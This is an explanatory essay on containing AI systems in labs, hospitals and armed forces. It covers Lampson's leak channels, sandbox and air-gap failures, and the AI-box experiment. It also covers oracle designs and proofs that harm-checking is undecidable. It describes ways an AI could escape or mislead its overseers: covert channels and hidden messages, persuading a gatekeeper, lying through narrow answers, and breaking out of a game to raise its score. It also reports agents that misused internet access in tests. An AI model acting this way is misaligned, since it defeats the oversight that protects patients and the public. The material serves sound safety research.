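# The Containment Problem for AI Systems in Military and Medical Settings

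## What containing an AI system requires

Containment means keeping an AI system's actions and effects within limits that the people responsible for it have set. Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when they asked how to run a program they did not trust, and researchers concerned about very capable AI later took it up again. Armed forces and hospitals face the problem in practice because both use software whose errors can kill people.

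Suppose a hospital installs an AI model to read chest scans. The scanner sends the model an image, and the model returns a short report and a marked copy of the image for a radiologist to check. The model's *intended environment* is the network, places, people and conditions for which its makers designed it and the hospital approved it. The *boundary* is whatever separates that environment from everything else. Part of it is technical (a firewall between the model's server and the internet), part physical (a locked server room) and part legal (an authorization that covers adults but not children). A *channel* is any route by which information or action crosses the boundary, whether or not anyone intended it to. Channels include the supplier's software updates, the error logs its engineers read and a technician's memory stick.

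An *escape* happens when the system runs or acts outside its intended environment without authorization. A model can do this by getting past a firewall. A model intended for adult scans also leaves its intended environment if a radiographer uses it on a child's scan, even though it is still behind the firewall.

In a hospital or an army, containment has to cover unintended harm whether or not the system stays within its boundary. Suppose a model misses a collapsed lung in an adult, on an approved scanner, and a tired radiologist signs the report. The model stayed within its approved use, but the patient is still worse off, and a firewall could not have prevented it. Research on advanced AI has had less to offer on this kind of harm because it has mostly concerned escape. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) deals with artificial general intelligence, meaning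 a system with roughly the human range of abilities. It defines containment as preventing such a system from tampering with its environment without authorization, and keeping observations of it trustworthy during tests. A scan reader could satisfy both conditions and still harm patients regularly.

A 2025 excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* uses "containment" much more broadly, to mean society's ability to control, limit or close down a whole technology at any stage.

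### Containment, alignment and security

Containment limits what an AI system can do, whatever its aims are, while alignment is the attempt to give it the right aims. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) separates the two in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures lead to an accident. In this case, the accident is an AI far more intelligent than humans seizing control and causing a global catastrophe, which happens only if six conditions all hold. Two of them are that containment fails and that human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, so in this model success at either one is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

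That reasoning does not apply to the scan reader. It missed the collapsed lung by mistake rather than because of a bad aim, so good aims would not have helped. Relying only on a model's instructions and training is also risky. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian government warned organisations that test AI for cyber security work against relying only on prompts or on the safeguards built into a model. Instructions and training influence what a model tends to do but do not limit what it can do.

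Security usually means keeping outsiders from getting in. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses the term for protection against deliberate attack, and uses safety for protection against unintended harm. The paper illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver will notice if noise has garbled the text. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key. The paper also gives the example of a medical AI that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases.

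AI agents don't fit this division well. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. If it probes its own server for weaknesses that would help it finish the task, no human attacker is involved, so this is a safety problem under Lin and colleagues' definitions. Yet the agent searches for gaps much as an intruder would, and a defence designed for random faults will fail against it for the same reason the checksum does. Containing a capable agent therefore requires using security tools against the agent itself.

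### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), the classic account of how information escapes from a confined program, describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. The customer's system already blocks the program from reading anything it has no permission to read, but the program may still fail to perform as advertised or leak the customer's data to its owner. Lampson thought the first harm more tolerable, because wrong outputs at least give the customer evidence for a claim, while a leak usually leaves no sign. This reasoning suits a billing program better than one used on a hospital ward, where the evidence of a wrong output may be a patient's death.

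He used the term *confinement problem* for the task of making it impossible for any program to leak, even one written to do so. He then listed seven ways a program could leak and sorted them into three kinds of channel.

The most direct method is *storage*, in which the program writes the data to a file that the program's owner can read later. A less direct method requires no writing. Many systems forbid a file from being open for reading and writing at the same time, so a program that can only read a file can still lock it by opening it and unlock it by closing it. The owner's program tries to open the same file for writing, and its success or failure conveys one bit of information. With two more files to synchronize the sender and receiver, the program can send a steady stream of bits.

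*Legitimate* channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill for the service, which the owner must see. The program can encode data in the amount charged. Restricting the bill's format cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder.

*Covert* channels are routes that nobody designed to carry information. A program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from how fast its own work runs. The signal is noisy, but information theory supplies codes that get a message through noise reliably, however weak the signal, provided its strength is not zero. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives a version for AI: a system that controls its processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code. (Later usage is looser than Lampson's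 and counts the file-lock trick as covert as well.)

A channel's low speed gives little protection. At one bit per second, a channel carries 86,400 bits a day, or about 10,800 characters of text. For the hospital, that would be enough to hold the names and diagnoses of a hundred patients.

Lampson also proposed rules for closing the leaks. Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would work, but he called it "quite impractical" because even reading input or sharing processor time involves the operating system. The operating system therefore has to be trustworthy, and any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed *masking*, in which the customer, not the program, determines what goes into them. The customer works out the bill in advance, and the operating system slows the program down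 or adds pointless disk activity until its visible behaviour matches what the customer specified. This reduces performance, possibly by a lot. Accepting some leakage and limiting its rate reduces performance less.

A rule such as "no unmonitored channel" is hard to satisfy because somebody must first list every channel. Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own argument that confinement is possible explicitly assumed that his seven examples were a complete list. Programs that share a processor, a disk or a power supply can affect one another through it, and engineers share those things because sharing is efficient. People who monitor a channel may also fail to understand what passes through it. Babcock and colleagues noted that an AI asked to produce images might hide messages in them, or hide code that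 exploits a flaw in the software that displays them. The scan reader's marked-up images are this kind of channel.

The bluntest remedy is an *air gap*, which physically separates a computer or network from outside networks, so that data is meant to move only when a person carries it across. An air gap removes many channels at once, but a person can still carry data out on a memory stick, and researchers have moved data off air-gapped machines by radio, sound and heat. Babcock and colleagues noted that developers may also create their own connections to get around technical problems, and that an air gap does nothing to keep test records trustworthy.

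A *sandbox* is the software counterpart, a test environment that software separates from other systems. One common form is a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues described virtual machines as a significant improvement with occasional bugs. But Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relayed a trial published by the security firm Trail of Bits in which the model GPT 5.6-Cyber defeated virtual machines so often that the tester concluded an off-the-shelf one will not contain a modern agent with hacking skills. Even giving the machine a display adds code that the agent can attack.

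### Five questions for every case

Containment depends on more than how strong the barriers around a system are. The same five questions apply to each of the following cases from AI laboratories, armed forces and medicine.

1. What was the boundary?
2. What had to cross it?
3. Who or what could stop the system?
4. Could they act before the harm happened?
5. What happened once the system stopped?

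For the scan reader, the answer to the second question rules out complete isolation, because images must come in and reports must go out. The third question has two kinds of answer: a mechanism, such as the firewall, and a *gatekeeper*, such as the radiologist, who decides what may cross the boundary or whether the system may act. Gatekeepers are subject to *automation bias*, which means they tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, so a signature on every report is weaker evidence of control than it looks.

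The fifth question, what happens when the system is switched off, is easy to forget because for most office software the effects are minor. If the hospital switches off the scan reader, radiologists go back to reading every image themselves, more slowly. Being off is a *safe state* for the scan reader, meaning a condition people can put a system in, when it fails or they stop it, without causing harm. Many machines can't easily be put in a safe state. A ventilator that stops is an emergency, and switching off an air-defence battery during a raid leaves the people under it exposed.

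### The timing condition

The fourth question has an exact form. Counting from the moment the system goes wrong, containment holds only if

**time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to irreversible harm**

The security writer Winn Schwartau proposed a forerunner in 1999, P > D + R, meaning that a barrier must hold for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it. He applied it to a jewellery store whose window offers no protection. The alarm and the police together take 121 seconds, so robbers who need two minutes get away. It is useful to split his "reaction" into deciding and stopping because the two fail for different reasons. In February 2014, for example, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked the plane and flew it to Geneva. He told ground control about the hijacking, but the plane landed at 6:02 in the morning without a Swiss Air Force escort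 because the air force did not then fly before eight on weekdays.

In a hypothetical case, software controls a drip that sedates a patient, and an error sets the flow at ten times the right rate. If no one intervenes, the patient suffers permanent brain damage after 480 seconds. The oxygen monitor sounds an alarm after 150 seconds. A nurse needs 120 seconds to reach the bed and work out that the drip is the cause, then 90 seconds to clamp the line and support the patient's breathing. The total response time is 360 seconds, and the patient recovers with two minutes to spare. At night, one nurse covers two wards, and reaching the bed and finding the cause takes 300 seconds. The total is then 540 seconds, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage even though the software, alarm and clamp are the same.

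The time to stop in this example includes the breathing support, because the drug already in the blood keeps working after the line is shut. Containment requires stopping the drug's effect, which can take much longer than stopping the machine. Besides a faster nurse, another remedy is a valve that physically cannot pass more than twice the normal flow. With that valve, the harm might take 40 minutes instead of eight, giving even the night shift enough time to respond.

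For some actions, the right-hand side of the inequality is close to zero. Nobody can recall a fired bullet or a patient record that has reached the internet. No monitoring is fast enough for such actions, so the control has to come before them. One such control is an *interlock*, which makes a dangerous action impossible unless set conditions hold. Where there is time to react, operators should measure the stopping time, and the Australian guidance accordingly tells them to test their emergency shutdown procedures.

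### Systems that must act on the world

Isolating an AI system makes it less useful. Babcock and colleagues observed that limiting an AI's output to a few multiple-choice answers would address the danger of it persuading people to release it, but would also severely reduce its uses. People who propose boxing an advanced AI, which means isolating it and restricting its communication with the world, mostly accept this loss. Testers sometimes do not. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) reported that it had given agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, and that in a few runs the agents used that access against real systems.

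The conflict between containment and usefulness is sharper for weapons and medical treatments, which are useful only through their effects on the world. A laboratory can learn a good deal from a model that never affects anything outside its server, but an interceptor missile has to leave its launcher to protect anyone, and a radiation machine has to emit a beam to cure anyone. These necessary effects are also the dangerous ones. The beam that destroys a tumour can also destroy healthy tissue a few centimetres away. A weapon is meant to do harm, so containing it means controlling where and on whom the harm falls.

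In these two sectors, the danger comes mainly through what Lampson called the legitimate channel. His remedy for that channel was masking, in which the customer determines in advance what goes through it. But a doctor who could work out every dose beforehand would have little need for software to choose doses, and much the same is true of a commander choosing targets. A looser form of masking is still practicable, such as a maximum dose or a limit on the area and class of target. The system chooses within those limits and can still choose wrongly.

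## Proposals to box an advanced AI and the AI-box experiment

People proposed boxing advanced AI decades before there was any system that might need it. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected machines to become more intelligent than people, argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine the machines' results and use them safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

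Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. While a master spends one minute on a message, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, some piece of helpful advice would also happen to set the prisoner free. The masters decide far too slowly to satisfy the timing condition for containment.

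The analogy assumes that the prisoner not only thinks fast but also understands houses and masters already and wants to leave. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. His argument therefore depends on the AI understanding people and having some goal that escape would serve. Vinge also objected that Drexler's rules, if strict enough to be safe, would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. The same objection applies to any box that makes an AI much less useful.

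### The AI-box experiment

Vinge's prisoner gets out through the people who read its messages. In the early 2000s, some people who discussed advanced AI online were confident that they could prevent this simply by refusing to let the AI out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who disagreed, offered to play the AI in a text chat against anyone who held this view. The other player would be the gatekeeper, who alone could let the AI out. If the gatekeeper didn't do so, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum.

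He set out full rules after the second game:

- The two players talk for an agreed minimum time, at least two hours in his own games, and the gatekeeper has to stay engaged.
- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal without a reason.
- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world.
- Only a voluntary release counts. An AI player who tricks the gatekeeper into typing the words of release has not won, and neither has one who gets the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
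- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum, although Yudkowsky wrote that he had kept to the AI player's restrictions in both. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July 2002 for $20, and both let him out. People later offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. He was let out in three of the five games, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on AI systems that only answer questions, gives the same count.

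Justin Corwin played the AI far more often than Yudkowsky, in 26 games according to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place. Corwin approached his own gatekeepers and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him. According to LessWrong's summary, the two men together won on "many - but not all" occasions. The summary does not count Corwin's wins separately, so his success rate cannot be calculated from it. A player who posted as Tuxedage reported two wins in 2013, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* is a losing gatekeeper's account of a later game.

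### How much the games can show

In a 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky wrote that people kept telling him they could not imagine anything an AI might say that would persuade them against their will, and that he meant the games to show they were wrong. He produced several counterexamples, and one is enough to refute the claim that nobody could be persuaded. But they do not measure how often real gatekeepers would fail, and Yudkowsky described his results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

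Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret deliberately. He wrote to the same list that if people could read them, they would tell themselves that those arguments would not have worked on them. That is a fair point about human psychology, but the secrecy makes the games nearly useless as research. Outsiders cannot check whether the players followed the rules, how seriously the gatekeeper took the role or what changed the gatekeeper's mind. They also cannot train gatekeepers to withstand an argument that only the players have seen.

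The gatekeepers also selected themselves. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Such people may be unusually stubborn, or unusually interested in the arguments of people like Yudkowsky. There was also no control group. A controlled experiment might randomly assign similar gatekeepers to high or low stakes, or to a skilled or unskilled AI player. In Yudkowsky's series, the stakes rose at the same time as the gatekeepers changed and he gained practice. Both of his losses came in the later, high-stakes games, which suggests that money makes people more determined to resist. The one gatekeeper who released him in those games, and who still supports boxing, has said that he had meant to be indifferent to the money and was curious about the method. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three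 releases would be compatible with a true release rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

It is also unclear how closely the game resembles a real box. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares the gatekeeper with a prison guard. It doubts that Yudkowsky could talk an actual prison guard into releasing him within a few hours, although he managed something similar in the game. A guard could lose their job, and the release would have real consequences. On the other hand, a gatekeeper in the game only has to resist a human for two hours, while a real one might face a more capable opponent for years. The rules also gave the AI player no credit for providing a harmful blueprint, which in reality could do as much damage as an escape.

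The games give a good reason not to let containment depend on one person's determination. They are much weaker evidence about an organisation in which no single employee can release the system. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers but had no time to do it himself. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, noted that only a few people would need to deal with a boxed AI directly, so a laboratory could screen and train them carefully. Those few people would then face all of the AI's attempts at manipulation.

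### Why a useful box has to leak

*The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, gives a more general argument against boxing that does not depend on the results of the AI-box experiment. Chalmers considered developing advanced AI inside a simulated world and studying its behaviour there before giving it any access to the real one. In the ideal case, which he called *leakproof*, no information would pass from the simulation to the outside. He concluded that this ideal was impossible or at least pointless, because anyone who observes the simulation receives information from it, and a simulation that nobody can observe is of no use.

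The argument has four steps:

1. A box is useful only if information comes out of it.
2. The information is useful only if it changes what people do.
3. A sufficiently capable system can predict roughly how people will respond to different outputs, and can choose its outputs accordingly.
4. Such a system can therefore affect the world through the people who use it, without leaving the box.

A boxed AI could influence people outside the box using only what Lampson called the legitimate channel, the output that a program is supposed to produce. A firewall can't prevent this without also blocking the output that users need.

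The conclusion that a boxed system can influence the world does not by itself imply that it would do serious harm. Doctors and weather forecasters also affect the world through people who act on what they say, and this is mostly a good thing. To conclude that the system would do serious harm, one must also assume that its goals conflict with those of its users and that the users cannot tell a harmful output from a helpful one. (An honest mistake can also do harm, but it doesn't require outwitting the users.) Those who reply to the argument mostly accept that some information must come out. They propose limiting how much the system can do with it, catching harmful outputs, or using the box only to learn about the system itself.

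### Oracles and narrower answers

An *oracle* is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, first suggested the name, according to LessWrong. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the fullest early treatment, analyses methods for controlling an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design.

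*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to that work, defends oracles as easier to specify than AI systems that act for themselves. Groups with opposed politics or religions would want to build very different values into an AI that ran things for them, but they could agree that an oracle is safe if it stays in its box and answers accurately. This is a real advantage, although it leaves open who may ask questions and what they may do with the answers.

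*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* and Babcock and colleagues discuss restrictions that protect against different things, and each restriction makes the system less useful in a different way.

| What the design restricts | Example | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A shielded cage in a bunker, with no moving parts under the AI's control | The AI has no means of building or breaking things | People must carry out every physical task |
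| Network | No connection to the internet | The AI cannot easily copy itself elsewhere | Moving data and tools in and out is slow |
| Bandwidth | A small number of short answers | Hidden messages take much longer to send | Users can ask less |
| Form of answers | "Yes", "no" or "undetermined" | The AI has little room to argue | No explanations, designs or plans |
| Memory | A reset after every run | The AI cannot easily pursue a plan across runs | It cannot build on earlier work |
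| Knowledge of the outside | A virtual world with few clues about the real one | The AI has less material for manipulating people | It is a poor adviser on the real world |

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* favours hardware precautions that are too simple to subvert. For example, an AI without limbs might hack an advanced electronic lock, but it cannot knock down a wall.

Simple arithmetic shows what narrow answers achieve. A choice among three answers carries at most 1.58 bits of information. An oracle that answers 20 such questions a day can therefore send at most about 32 bits, or four characters of text. A hidden message of 1,000 characters would take around eight months, even if the oracle devoted every answer to it and ignored the truth. If users let the oracle give probabilities to three figures, each answer carries about ten bits, and the same message takes 40 days.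 (Users may then need fewer follow-up questions, which offsets part of the risk.)

Yampolskiy developed this approach in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), which took up Chalmers's problem. He classified levels of communication with an AI by how much information the two sides can share. At the strict end, the AI answers only a few yes-or-no questions, and a secure procedure shuffles the answers before anyone sees them so that the AI cannot use their order to send a message. Babcock and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the limits should tighten as the system becomes more capable. They proposed that nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted AI above a certain level of intelligence, and that even its log files would need careful handling at a higher level.

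Babcock and colleagues believed that limits of this kind could stop even a superintelligent AI from tricking an operator into doing something dangerous. That seems too optimistic. Suppose engineers ask an oracle whether they can safely fill a new dam, and it answers "yes" when the truth is "no". The harm requires only one bit, in the format the designers approved. Restricting the answers makes it much harder for an AI to argue or smuggle out a message, but it does not make the answers true. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* acknowledges that an oracle could still use the content of its answers to push human development in a direction of its choosing. The paper also warns that society might come to depend on an oracle so heavily that nobody dared to switch it off, in which case being off would no longer be a safe state.

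Keeping the AI ignorant of the outside world would weaken the third step of the argument, since a system that knows nothing about people cannot easily predict them. Researchers disagree about how much ignorance is achievable. Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligent mind could work out a great deal about the world from very little data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that such knowledge requires a lot of gradual observation. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* takes the cautious view, because users cannot tell how much their questions reveal. Babcock and colleagues were more hopeful in 2017, arguing that researchers control everything a contained AI learns from. Developers of language models have since given up most of that advantage by training their models on enormous amounts of text written by people, much of it about people.

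### Checking the answers

If users can recognise a bad answer, they can let an oracle say more. Yampolskiy proposed restricting an AI to *safe questions*, which people could answer themselves given enough time and resources. The AI then saves time and money, and people can verify what it tells them. However, users give up the questions they most need help with. They can still ask some of these, because certain problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but multiplying them to check the result takes a fraction of a second. There is no similarly quick way to check a prediction about whether a new drug will cause cancer in 20 years.

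Checking every answer an oracle gives would use up most of the time it saves. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* therefore proposes checking a random sample of perhaps a thousand answers, chosen only after the oracle has replied so that it cannot know which ones people will check. If three in every thousand answers were false, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no false answers in the sample. Finding none is thus good evidence that the oracle is right more than 99% of the time, however many questions it has answered.

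That would be reassuring about an oracle that made occasional random errors. An oracle trying to mislead its users might need to lie only once. If it gives a million answers and one is a lie, a random check of a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. Users would do better to check every answer that could cause serious harm if false, such as the answer about the dam, and sample the rest.

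The same paper suggests asking several slightly different oracles the same question while preventing them from communicating. A lie then succeeds only if they all happen to tell the same one. This works best when the oracles are very different and know little about one another. If developers trained them on the same data by the same method, they may share the same faults and agree on a false answer without any coordination. Another proposal is to leave something valuable within the AI's reach, instruct the AI not to reach for it, and see whether it obeys. The paper describes this test as important during early development but almost worthless against a superintelligent system, which would recognise the trap.

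### Boxing as an aid to testing

The argument from usefulness is weaker when nobody intends to use the boxed AI as an adviser. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classed boxing as one of several forms of *capability control*, which limits what an AI can do. The others are incentives to behave well, deliberate limits on the AI's abilities, and *tripwires*, which monitor a system and shut it down if they detect something dangerous. Bostrom contrasted these with methods for giving the AI suitable motives, and regarded capability control as at best a temporary measure. Babcock and colleagues took the same view in 2017. They wanted to contain an AI so that researchers could test it safely, and only until the tests showed that it had acquired human values and would accept correction.

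Their 2016 paper explains why even an ordinary test might require one. Suppose developers train a very capable AI to get the highest possible score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already used bugs in similar games to run their own code, which would let a player set the score to the largest number the game can store, a little over two billion. If the software that reports the score can handle larger numbers, the AI could raise its score further by breaking out of the game and into the computer that runs it. It would then have left a restricted environment twice, raising its score enormously each time. This fills the gap in Vinge's analogy, because the AI needs no desire for freedom to escape while doing its assigned task.

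The example also shows why containment has to come before the tests. Researchers test an AI to find out what it can do and what it is likely to try, but if the AI turns out to be dangerous, the test itself may be unsafe. Babcock and colleagues set out six requirements for a container:

1. It prevents unintended inputs and outputs, including radio interference and data left over from earlier tests.
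2. It protects log files and debugging tools, so that researchers see what the AI actually computed and not what the AI chose to show them.
3. It supports reliable automatic checks that can shut the AI down, and that the AI can neither remove nor inspect in detail.
4. It makes runs reproducible, so that researchers can repeat suspicious behaviour and study it.
5. It allows researchers to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
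6. It keeps separate experiments from communicating with one another.

An air gap alone falls far short because most of these requirements concern whether the test can be trusted. No software available in 2016 met all six. Babcock and colleagues proposed combining several kinds of barrier, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the whole container, and adding alarms to catch an AI that had broken through only some of them. The alarms also depend on people, and in 2017 Babcock and colleagues warned that developers might ignore or disable one that seemed to give false warnings.

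Babcock and colleagues also sorted containment by how much it burdens developers. *Light* containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, and includes virtual machines, firewalls and sandboxes. *Medium* containment slows the work noticeably, for example through constant outside supervision that the laboratory tests with drills. *Heavy* containment severely reduces the AI's usefulness, for example by limiting it to yes-or-no answers or running it as an encrypted computation whose results nobody can read without the key. They expected responsible developers to accept medium containment but not heavy containment, which would make them fall behind their competitors, a concern similar to Vinge's point about rules.

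In 2016 they thought light containment was enough for the research of the time. That judgement is now out of date for AI agents with hacking skills, because the virtual machines that failed in the trial Schneier described were a form of light containment.

Testing also conflicts with restricting what the AI knows about people. To find out whether an AI has learned what people value, researchers have to give it information about people's preferences, which would also help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues hoped that some selection of this information might be enough for learning values but too little for manipulation. They did not identify one, and expected laboratories to need safeguards that still work when the AI knows a good deal about its guards.

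## What has been proved for and against containment

Vinge's and Chalmers's arguments against boxing rest on judgements about how people and very capable machines would behave. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) offered a mathematical proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They argued that total containment is impossible in principle because no program can always tell in advance whether another program will harm people. The proof is sound, but its result is weaker than the paper's title.

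### The halting problem

The proof starts from a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever. The *halting problem* is to find a single method that correctly determines, in finite time, whether any given program will finish on any given input. Running the program doesn't solve the problem, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

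Turing showed that no such method exists. Suppose someone had written a checker, Halt(P, I), that is right about every program P and input I. Another programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and does the following:

1. It runs Halt(P, P) to find out whether P would halt when given its own text as input.
2. If the answer is "halts", Contrary loops forever.
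3. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.

When Contrary is run on its own text, it loops forever if Halt's output is "halts" and stops if Halt's output is "runs forever". Halt is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*.

### Why a perfect harm-checker cannot exist

Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(R, D), where R is a program and D is its input, which could be as complex as the state of the world. The function always finishes, returning "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it would not. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the run in the first case and allows it in the second. Containment in their sense therefore requires allowing harmless actions as well as stopping harmful ones.

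They then build a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T, with an input I for it, and has two steps:

1. Run T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. Harm people.

The second step is a fixed routine that takes a finite time, such as fully opening the valve on a sedation drip. HaltHarm reaches that step only if T finishes, so it harms people exactly when T halts on I. A perfect Harm function, applied to HaltHarm, would therefore show whether T halts on I without running T. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so a perfect Harm function cannot exist.

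In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the example of a short program that checks the even numbers from four upwards and does something forbidden only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. It dates from the eighteenth century and was still unproved in November 2026. Anyone who certified the program as safe would have proved the conjecture.

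No algorithm can therefore decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. The theorem does not rule out a correct answer about any particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not start a nuclear war, though they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligent machine.

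The proof extends from programs in general to a particular machine by assuming that the machine can simulate any other program and can perform at least one harmful action. Under the first assumption, engineers cannot avoid the theorem by studying only that machine, because its input can describe any program. This assumption is reasonable for an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, but not for a simple drip controller.

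They also invoke Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that containment depends on more than inputs and outputs. Two programs can give identical answers while one of them briefly writes a secret into memory, where an observer could read it. Fox concludes that the decidability of containment remains open. Rice's theorem does not cover his definition, as he says, but a construction like HaltHarm could probably prove that containment is undecidable under it. Consider a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then prints the secret. If the computation does not itself write out the secret, the program is contained exactly when the computation never ends.

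### Real machines are finite

Turing's argument requires unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states. If it receives no new input, within 2^M steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A checker could therefore determine whether it halts by simulating it for 2^M steps.

In principle, this means the theorem does not apply to real machines, but the simulation can take far too long to be practical. With 64 bits of memory, enough for eight letters, it could take 585 years at a billion steps per second, and each extra bit doubles the time. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, add that the checker has to be a much larger computer than the one it checks. Checking the checker would require an even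 larger computer.

Checking for harm within a time limit is more practical. To learn whether a program does harm in its first hour, engineers can run it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proved that any checker that is always right must use essentially the whole time limit on some programs. An isolated run also needs the inputs that the system would receive in use, and a drip controller's inputs depend on how the patient responds.

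Such hard cases are not typical. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the checker. This finding is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for code written by a capable AI that might benefit from defeating the checker.

### A checker that refuses when in doubt

A gatekeeper does not have to be right about every program. It can approve only what it can prove safe and refuse everything else.

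Suppose an AI writes short programs for the sedation drip, and the hospital forbids a flow above 10 millilitres an hour. The programs can perform any calculation, but they can change the flow only through the instruction "set flow to" followed by a plain number. The checker reads each program once, without running it, and approves it only if every number in those instructions is 10 or less.

| Program | Does it break the rule? | Checker's decision |
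|---|---|---|
| Set flow to 5. | No | Approve |
| Set flow to 5. Wait an hour. Set flow to 50. | Yes | Refuse |
| If 2 + 2 = 5, set flow to 50. Otherwise, set flow to 5. | No | Refuse |
| Look for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. If there is one, set flow to 50. | Nobody knows | Refuse |
| Look for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. If there is one, set flow to 8. | No | Approve |

The checker never approves a program that breaks the rule, because the flow can exceed 10 only through an instruction that the checker would have detected. It also approves the last program, although nobody knows whether it stops. Its only error is rejecting the third program, which is safe.

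A better checker could do the sum and approve that program too, but no series of improvements will remove every mistake. Pérez-Acle proved that any checker of this kind with *n* bits of rules must fail to approve some safe program of about *n* bits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) similarly proves that any fixed verifier that never approves a bad system cannot certify good systems above some level of complexity.

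Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can tackle undecidable problems approximately, and conclude that the best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The drip checker shows that all of these errors can be refusals, but refusing a safe program in a hospital may still delay treatment. The checker also guarantees only that the programs it passes follow the hospital's rule. Ten millilitres an hour may be too much for a frail patient, and a program that sets the flow to zero would pass even if the patient needed the drug.

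Rules that require a system to do something are harder to check than prohibitions. Someone who watches a program for long enough will catch any forbidden action. But Pérez-Acle showed that no procedure can reliably confirm either compliance or violation when the rule is that the program must eventually answer every request. An answer that has not come yet may still come. Adding a deadline, such as one minute, makes a violation easy to detect. Compliance and violation are also both hard to confirm for confidentiality, which in his model requires a program's published output to be the same whichever of two secrets it holds. If one version of the output is shorter so far, an observer cannot tell whether it has stopped or is merely slow.

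### Verifying one system at a time

People can also prove properties of particular programs. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI, but accepts that they can completely verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that verification works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions.

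About 40 tiny abstract machines, each with five internal states, show how hard it can be to prove that a program never stops. They appeared to run forever, but nobody had proved it until 2024, when the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled these cases with a computer-checked proof. Hard cases can therefore be settled with enough work, but these took decades even though each machine's complete rules fit on a postcard.

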